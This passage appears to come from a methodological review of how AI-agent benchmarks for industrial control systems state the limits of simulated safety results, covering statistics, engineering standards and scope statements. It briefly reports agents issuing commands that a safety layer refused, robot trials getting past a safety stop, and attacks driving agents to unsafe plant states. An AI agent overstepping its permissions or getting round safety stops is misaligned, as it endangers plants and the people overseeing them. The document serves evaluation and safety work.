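The benefit depends on the simulator failing in the same runs as the real plant. If the simulator's two violations had occurred in pairs where the real plant had none, the estimate would still be 10%, but the interval would widen to about 0% to 20%, which is worse than using the real runs alone. Li and colleagues report the same limit for SureSim, a method that combines many simulated robot trials with a few paired real ones. When the paired outcomes were weakly correlated, adding simulated trials did not improve precision over real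 trials alone. An analyst can reduce this risk by multiplying every S in the formula by a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the formula unchanged and 0 uses only the real runs.

The interval of 3% to 17% is rough because it rests on only three mismatched pairs. If the simulator never shows a violation that the real plant lacks, an exact binomial calculation for 3 out of 50 gives a rate of 1.3% to 16.5% for violations the simulator misses. Adding the simulated 4% gives a total of about 5% to 21%. By either calculation, the real rate is unlikely to be as low as 2%.

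### What the correction assumes

The pairs have to be a random sample of the scenarios that the 2,000 runs represent, and those scenarios have to resemble the work the agent will do. If engineers choose 50 convenient scenarios, or only the ones they consider safe, they measure the simulator's error only for those scenarios. For example, a simulated tank with an instant valve may match the real tank perfectly during slow fills at low levels. The correction from such runs would be close to zero and would not include the simulator's error after an order to close the valve at 1.95 m. For the same reason, the 33 robot trials that got past the safety stop could not serve as the real half of a paired sample.

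The pairs also have to be independent. If a valve sticks one afternoon and stays stuck for ten runs, those runs are closer to one observation than to ten. A loose match of starting states makes the differences noisier and the interval wider, but it does not bias the estimate as long as both halves of the pairs come from the right mix of scenarios.

The simulator must stay the same throughout. If engineers use the 50 pairs to improve it, they need new pairs to measure the remaining error. They also have to choose the number of pairs beforehand or use a statistical method designed for repeated looks at the data. Li and colleagues describe a study of robot software updates in which researchers simulated a developer who keeps checking a paired test and stops as soon as the result is favourable. Useless updates passed 16% of the time, about three times the intended rate.

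Scoring errors matter too when the rates are low. The Toyota Research Institute rechecked about 27% of its real robot trials and found that the success rate was off by 2.3%. An error of that size would hardly affect a comparison between success rates of 40% and 60%, but it is more than half of a violation rate of 4%.

### Why rare accidents escape the method

Suppose the agent causes a serious accident in one real run out of 1,000, through a fault that the simulator lacks. Fifty pairs have a 95% chance of containing no such accident. If the simulated runs contain none either, every paired difference is zero. The formula then gives an accident rate of 0% with an interval of zero width, even though the 50 real runs rule out only rates above about 6%. The 2,000 accident-free simulated runs cannot lower that limit, because the pairs contain no accident that would show whether the simulator can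 predict one.

More pairs would help, but a bound of 0.1% would need 3,000 clean runs, which at three hours each would occupy the plant for more than a year. To estimate damage, researchers would also have to let accidents happen. Zhang and colleagues rightly stopped after equipment was damaged, but that ended the collection of the data needed for that estimate.

Researchers can compare simulated and real runs on outcomes that are harmless and more frequent than accidents, such as commands that a safety layer refuses. In 14 runs at the air-handling plant, the safety layer refused 25 commands, and none took effect. A simulator that predicted such refusals well would help find agents that overstep their permissions. To use refusals to estimate the risk of accidents, engineers would still need to know how many of the refused commands were dangerous. Eleven of the 25 were attempts to follow the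 plant's own advice.

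## How benchmark authors state the limits of their claims

How accurate a simulation has to be depends on the decision someone will base on it. Suppose a benchmark reports that an agent never overfilled a simulated tank in 300 runs. A researcher choosing between two prompts can use that result without further checks, because a wrong choice would waste only an afternoon. An engineer deciding whether to let the agent run a real tank needs to know how the simulated valve behaved and whether anyone has compared it with a real one. The benchmark's authors cannot know which of these people will read their paper. Both readers depend on its scope statement, where the authors state what their results do and do not support.

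### What a decision requires of a model

ASME V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018, sets out a procedure for deciding how much evidence of accuracy a model needs. Engineers first state the question they want to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. They then rate the risk of relying on the model, which rises with the harm a wrong decision could do and with how much the decision rests on the model rather than on other evidence. The greater the risk, the more evidence they need that the model is accurate enough.

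A tank model with an instant valve can face very different demands although its equations stay the same:

| Decision | Model's influence | Harm if the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two prompts to test next | High | Low |
| At what level to order a real valve shut, with a timed test of the valve before use | Low | High |
| At what level to order a real valve shut, with no further test | High | High |

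A rough model is good enough to start with if someone times the real valve before use, because the timing will show the model's error. Without that test, whether the tank spills depends entirely on the model's accuracy.

NASA-STD-7009, a standard for models and simulations that NASA developed after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, has separate ratings for several aspects of a model, including its verification, validation and input data quality. It also directs analysts to warn decision-makers when a use violates the model's assumptions, and to give at least a rough estimate of the effect.

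In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) apply the same principle to tests of AI systems. They argue that a coarse model may be enough for debugging, but that a claim about deployment needs evidence for every part of the simulation that its safety argument depends on.

### Tests that follow simulation

Process engineers do not ask a simulation to carry a safety claim alone. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, covers a system's whole life, from design to operation and maintenance. For the tank's interlock, the tests along the way might look like this:

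| Stage | What engineers test | A fault that earlier stages would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The logic that closes the inlet at 1.90 m | |
| Factory acceptance test | The actual controller, at the supplier's works, with an artificial level signal | A faulty output module |
| Site test | The installed chain from level sensor to valve | Crossed wires, or a valve that closes too slowly |
| Periodic proof test | The same chain after months of service | A corroded level switch |

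Passing the tests at one stage does not rule out the faults that later stages test for, because the parts that could have them were absent or new. Singh and colleagues point out, for example, that a repeatable simulation cannot establish how fast a hardware relay responds. The later tests do not make the earlier ones redundant either. Singh and colleagues also note that a field trial cannot reconstruct a software timing error that nobody logged.

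Moving from simulation to hardware requires separate tests, because a delayed message that could only corrupt a number in simulation can reach a powered actuator on a test bench. Singh and colleagues recommend sending old and late commands at this point and recording how the safety relay responds. Engineers should also check that recovery from a fault doesn't silently restore the software's authority to move the equipment. A software stop command is a poor safeguard if it waits in the same blocked queue as the command it is meant to cancel, so an emergency stop for an agent should not pass through the tool server that carries the agent's commands.

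It is harder to say how long a test result remains valid for an agent than for an interlock. Engineers who change an interlock's program know that they have to test it again. But a company that hosts an agent's language model can change the model without any action by the plant's engineers, who may not know that they need to repeat the test. A scope statement for an agent therefore needs to identify the versions of the model, prompt and tools, because a change to any of them can alter the agent's behaviour.

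Most benchmarks for industrial agents use only simulation. PLCBench covers part of a factory test, because commercial PLCs run the control programs.

### The weakest relevant evidence sets the limit

Singh and colleagues at Fujitsu Research of Europe propose a rule for judging how far such evidence goes. They use "sandbox" for any bounded and instrumented test environment, which may be a simulator, a digital twin, a physical testbed or a supervised field trial. A claim from a sandbox should name the system, the tests actually run, the property that held in them, the remaining uncertainty and the assumptions. Only those assumptions can connect the test result to a claim about deployment.

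The paper defines fifteen kinds of evidence, such as observability (whether the logs captured what matters), timing, network realism, actuator and plant realism, and measured agreement with the real world. A reviewer grades each one as Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent for a particular claim. Strong requires documented measurements that others can inspect. Moderate means that the capability is plausible and documented but the checks are incomplete, and Weak covers partial or stand-in evidence. The grade for the whole claim can be no higher than

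L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D)

D is the claim, Rel(D) is the set of evidence types whose failure would by itself defeat the claim, and e(d) is the grade of evidence type d. The grades are not averaged, so if the valve's response matters to the claim and the evidence for it is Weak, the claim stays Weak even after another 10,000 simulated runs.

In one worked example, Singh and colleagues consider a hypothetical claim that a program would protect some other water plant because it detects attacks on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed with real controllers and instruments. They grade observability, containment and network realism as Strong. They grade as Weak the evidence that the attacks resemble those the other plant would face and the evidence that results from one plant carry over to the other. The claim is capped at Weak even though SWaT is a physical plant, because its equipment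 differs from the other plant's.

The developers could instead claim only that the detector behaved in a certain way on the recorded plant and attacks. This narrower claim needs neither of the two Weak items, though it still needs accurate measurements and correct labels for the attacks. The paper does not grade it, but under the paper's rule the cap would rise to Strong if all the remaining necessary evidence is Strong.

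The same can be done with the 300 tank runs. Assume that the logs are complete, the scenarios are a reasonable but unchecked sample, and nobody has tested a real tank:

| Claim | Weakest evidence it needs | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never set a level above 1.80 m in these runs | Complete logs | Strong |
| The agent will rarely do so in similar simulated runs | An unchecked sample of scenarios | Moderate |
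| The agent will not overflow a real tank | Any comparison with a real tank | Absent |

All three claims rest on the same 300 runs, and an author in a hurry could start a paragraph with the claim in the top row and end it with the claim in the bottom row.

If the claim is that a tank will not overflow, and an independent interlock can close the inlet, the claim may not depend on the agent's judgement. It then depends on the interlock's sensor, response time and valve. The agent's view of the plant still matters if the agent and the interlock use the same level sensor, because one false reading could make both fail. Singh and colleagues therefore give no automatic credit for adding a safety layer, which needs its own evidence.

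The rule depends on someone deciding what belongs in Rel(D), and a reviewer who forgets the valve will give the claim too high a grade. The grades in the paper's examples are self-assigned and based on described set-ups, not new experiments. According to the paper, the cap is not a probability of safety, and Strong grades throughout do not prove a claim, because faults can arise from combinations. The cap also does not set how strong the evidence must be for a given decision, which ASME V&V 40 addresses.

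Narrowing a claim is also almost too easy, because any study can reach Strong by claiming only what its log records. The narrower claim helps readers only if the paper keeps to it in the title, abstract and conclusion as well as in the limitations section.

### Where the limits appear

Three of the benchmarks allow a direct comparison of abstract, limitations and conclusion.

| Benchmark | What the abstract says about the simulation | What the authors disclaim later | How the conclusion puts the result |
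|---|---|---|---|
| PLCWorld, by Kim and colleagues | Plant responses are simulated and tasks synthetic | No comparison with measurements from real equipment; unmodelled hazards lie outside the scope | Passing earlier checks does not ensure task completion or safety |
| PLCBench, by Zhou and colleagues | The process is a reduced-order simulation | No study of equipment damage, plant-wide effects or operators' responses | Agents can complete attacks from network to process in the laboratory |
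| NRT-Bench, by Lee and colleagues | The control room is simulated | The plant is an abstract text simulator, so results do not concern reactor physics | Attackers can drive a team of agents to a "physically unsafe state" |

All three abstracts disclose the most basic limit, which is that the plant is simulated, but none says whether anyone has compared the simulation with a real plant. PLCBench describes its process as "reduced-order", which a specialist would understand to mean simplified. The words "simulated" and "simulation" do not appear in the conclusion of any of the three papers.

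Kim and colleagues call their measure *observed* safety violations, and explain that if a program crashes halfway through a run, a clean record means only that no violation occurred before the crash. They also disclose that the industrial files behind the tasks are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how well the tasks reflect them. In a separate ethics statement, they say that the safety score is not a certification, and that any use on real equipment needs independent engineering review and validation for that equipment.

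Their abstract is less clear because it uses "validation" for the practitioners' review and the tests of the evaluator and the code. Someone who reads only the abstract could believe that the plant model had been validated in the engineering sense, but they state in the limitations section that it had not.

In the PLCBench paper, Zhou and colleagues say that they found no new vulnerabilities in the manufacturers' products, and that the gaps in protection are in the control programs they configured. They also decline to attribute the agents' trouble with two of the PLCs to the communication protocols.

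Other passages in the paper claim more than the evidence supports. The conclusion refers to "validated laboratory HIL settings" (HIL means hardware-in-the-loop). The validation checked that the control loop worked, stayed stable without an agent and could reach the hazardous state, but it did not compare the simulated tanks with real ones. Zhou and colleagues also compare the way the agents turn control access into a physical outcome with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran. The comparison is reasonable for the skill involved, since an attacker in both cases has to work out which variables affect the process, but not for the damage, because PLCBench has no equipment that could break.

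The NRT-Bench paper ties some of its limits to specific results. With all ten optional guardrails and the safety adviser switched on, attacks on a plant at steady state succeeded in 1.4% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 43.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues warn that this contrast comes from one configuration and one random seed, and call such large differences "motivating rather than definitive".

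Yet the caption of the table with that result says that both models faced an "identical attack workload". The text explains elsewhere that the attacking model wrote new messages for each one, so the rates partly depend on which messages it happened to write. Someone who copies only the table will miss this limit.

Lee and colleagues state another limit in their discussion but omit it from their conclusion. In the discussion, they call the benefit of their proposed panel of models an upper bound and note that a working panel would have to cope with delays, costs and disagreements. An attacker might also find out which member is weakest. In the conclusion, Lee and colleagues call variety among models "the dominant axis for further risk reduction", although nobody has built or tested the panel.

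CritBench contains the boldest description of a simulation. Keppler and colleagues write that its server "accurately mirrors physical substation hardware", and they explain in the same passage that the server runs standard industrial protocols and that a separate program tracks its state. Those are good reasons to expect realistic replies to network messages, but the breaker is only a stored value. The design would support the narrower claim that the server accurately mirrors the network interface of substation hardware.

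CritBench also reports in its abstract that models struggle to manipulate "live systems". Its breakers are live in the programmer's sense, as part of a running system that responds to commands, but they don't carry voltage, which is what "live" means to an electrician. A paper about substations will have both programmers and electricians among its readers.

### Three meanings of "physical"

The word "physical" causes the same problem on a larger scale. Zhou and colleagues compare PLCBench with eight earlier studies in a table whose last column is headed "Physical validation". PLCBench gets a full tick there and is the only one of the nine with full ticks in every column. In the text, they describe the missing kind of assessment as one in which an agent achieves "a physically realized objective", but the objective in PLCBench is a level or temperature that a computer calculates.

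A likely defense of PLCBench's term "physical validation" is that specialists in industrial security use "physical" as the opposite of "cyber". Many earlier studies end their evaluation when a controller accepts a message. PLCBench also checks what happened to the process, using an independent record, so "physical validation" means that the evaluator confirmed the outcome from the state of the process. PLCBench states in both its abstract and its scope paragraph that the process is simulated, and two earlier studies get the same full tick for physical validation. Simulation was also the responsible choice, since the aim was to avoid damaging equipment.

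This is a fair defence against a charge of concealment, but readers could still misread the term. Engineers may take "physical validation" to mean that someone checked the simulated tanks against real ones, or ran the attack on real tanks. The tick also appears in a table comparing studies, where a reader may look up one row without reading the definition. "Process-state verification" would have made the same distinction without suggesting either.

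NRT-Bench contrasts its measure of harm with that of most tests of hostile messages to language models, which count a success when the model writes something harmful, often as judged by another language model. Lee and colleagues wanted harm to depend on what happens to the plant, so they call a lost safety function a physical harm and its measurement "objective". The measurement is objective in that fixed rules produce it, but Lee and colleagues built both the rules and the plant. If the simulated pressure falls faster than it would in a reactor, the rules will still record the loss of a safety function.

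"Physical" can mean the process as opposed to the network, an effect on a plant as opposed to harmful text, or real equipment as opposed to a simulation. A plant manager is likely to assume it means real equipment. Kim and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by calling their simulated outcomes "plant-level", though a hurried reader can still think the plant is real.

The comparison table in PLCWorld gives the benchmark full credit for assessing whether tasks succeed at the plant. An earlier study, LLM4PLC, gets only partial credit, although it included a demonstration with physical equipment. This ranking makes sense if the column measures how systematically a study judged task success, but not if it measures closeness to real machinery. LLM4PLC's one demonstration covers far less than PLCWorld's 100 tasks.

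Stating a result more exactly can take only a few more words. The PLCBench abstract reports that 75 of 240 episodes "sustain their respective physical objectives". It could have said that agents held a simulated process in a hazardous state in 75 of 240 episodes while a commercial PLC ran the control program. Anyone who quoted that sentence would also be quoting the limit.

### What a disclaimer should name

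A general disclaimer, such as "the simulation may not reflect real equipment", is short and covers omissions that the authors have not thought of, while a detailed list can look complete when it isn't. The authors may also be unable to say how an omission affects their result, because errors in a model can cancel out, as when a simulated tank omits both the real valve's delay and the overflow pipe.

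A disclaimer that is equally true of every simulator cannot help readers decide which results to trust. In PLCWorld, the lack of measurements from real equipment matters little for a program stuck in a circular wait, but it matters a great deal for one that passes by waiting a fixed time instead of checking the grip. If the disclaimer specified that response times were not measured on real equipment, readers could see that the
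second result is much less certain than the first.

Some authors state what their simulations leave out. Qin and colleagues say that their simulated robot could not drop the cup, and list the uses for which this would make the test harmful. Kim and colleagues note in an appendix that their simulation omits contact forces and mechanical deformation. In NRT-Bench, a set of fixed rules stands in for the person who approves the agents' riskier actions, and Lee and colleagues say that it is not meant to model a full human operator. Readers can then consider how a real supervisor might have acted differently, by catching a dangerous request that the rules approved or by giving in to pressure and approving one that the rules refused.

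It is harder to find out whether a simulation overstates or understates the danger. Lee and colleagues come close to answering this for their attacks. They replayed the same recorded messages to every model, and they say the results do not estimate how vulnerable a model is to an attacker who adapts to it. Such an attacker might therefore succeed more often than the published rates suggest. They give no such indication for the plant, so readers cannot tell whether a real reactor would lose a safety function sooner or later than the simulated one.

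The direction of a simulator's error also depends on the claim being tested. PLCBench's valves respond instantly. In a test of accidents, this would normally make an agent look too safe, because a late order to close still works. In a test of attacks, it could make the agent look too dangerous, because instant valves make it easier to hold a tank in an unusual state. Slow valves, however, could delay the plant's own protection, which would help the attacker. A study that reuses the equipment to test for accidents therefore needs a new scope statement.

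A wrong belief about the direction of a model's error can be worse than no belief about it. In 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and engineers used a model called Crater to estimate the damage to the heat-protection tiles. The foam was far larger than the debris in the tests behind the model. As the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later reported, Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because they thought the model overestimated damage. That belief rested on experience with much smaller debris. The shuttle broke up during re-entry, although the fatal damage was to a different part of the wing.

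Authors should say that a result is "too high" or "too low" only where they can give a reason, and write "unknown" elsewhere. "Unknown" is still useful to readers who would otherwise assume that the result was cautious. After these specific statements, authors can add a general one about omissions they did not foresee. It also helps to publish the margin in each run as well as the verdict. Readers with a slower valve cannot adjust a report that says only that the tank did not overflow, but if the report includes how high the water was when the valve closed, they can calculate how much delay their own tank would tolerate.

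### A scope statement for the tank

Suppose the simulated tank has a floor area of 1 m² and overflows at 2.00 m. Its inlet admits 20 litres per second, and nothing flows out. The agent receives requests for a new water level and can change only the setpoint. A simulated PLC orders the valve shut when the water reaches that level, and the interlock is off. In the abstract, the authors could write:

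The agent never caused an overflow in 300 runs on a simulated tank whose valve closed instantly, but nobody has tested it on a real tank.

The limitations section could then begin:

> The water, the valve, the level sensor and the PLC were all simulated. Starting levels were drawn at random between 0.50 m and 1.50 m, and requests between 0.60 m and 1.80 m. The highest setpoint the agent chose was 1.80 m. With 95% confidence, the overflow rate is below 1% for further runs of this kind with the same model, prompt and tools. Nobody has compared the simulated tank with a real one, so this figure is not an estimate for any real tank.

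A table would follow with the known omissions and their effect:

| What the simulation leaves out | Effect on the overflow rate |
|---|---|
| The valve's dead time and stroke time | Too low. At a setpoint of 1.80 m, a real tank of this size overflows if the dead time plus half the stroke time exceeds 10 seconds |
| A valve that sticks open or leaks | Too low |
| A level sensor that reads below the true level | Too low |
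| An interlock, an overflow pipe or an operator who steps in | Too high, provided that they work |
| Water drawn by the rest of the plant | Too high, because the real level would rise more slowly |
| Pressure changes in the supply pipe | Unknown |
| All of these together, and anything not listed | Unknown |

The statement would end with the uses that the authors do and do not support:

> These results can help compare how agents choose setpoints and identify agents that choose unsafe ones. They do not support removing an interlock or choosing the highest safe setpoint for a real tank. Before using the agent on a real tank, engineers should measure the installed valve's delay, test the interlock from sensor to valve, and repeat the simulation runs with that delay and with a valve that sticks.
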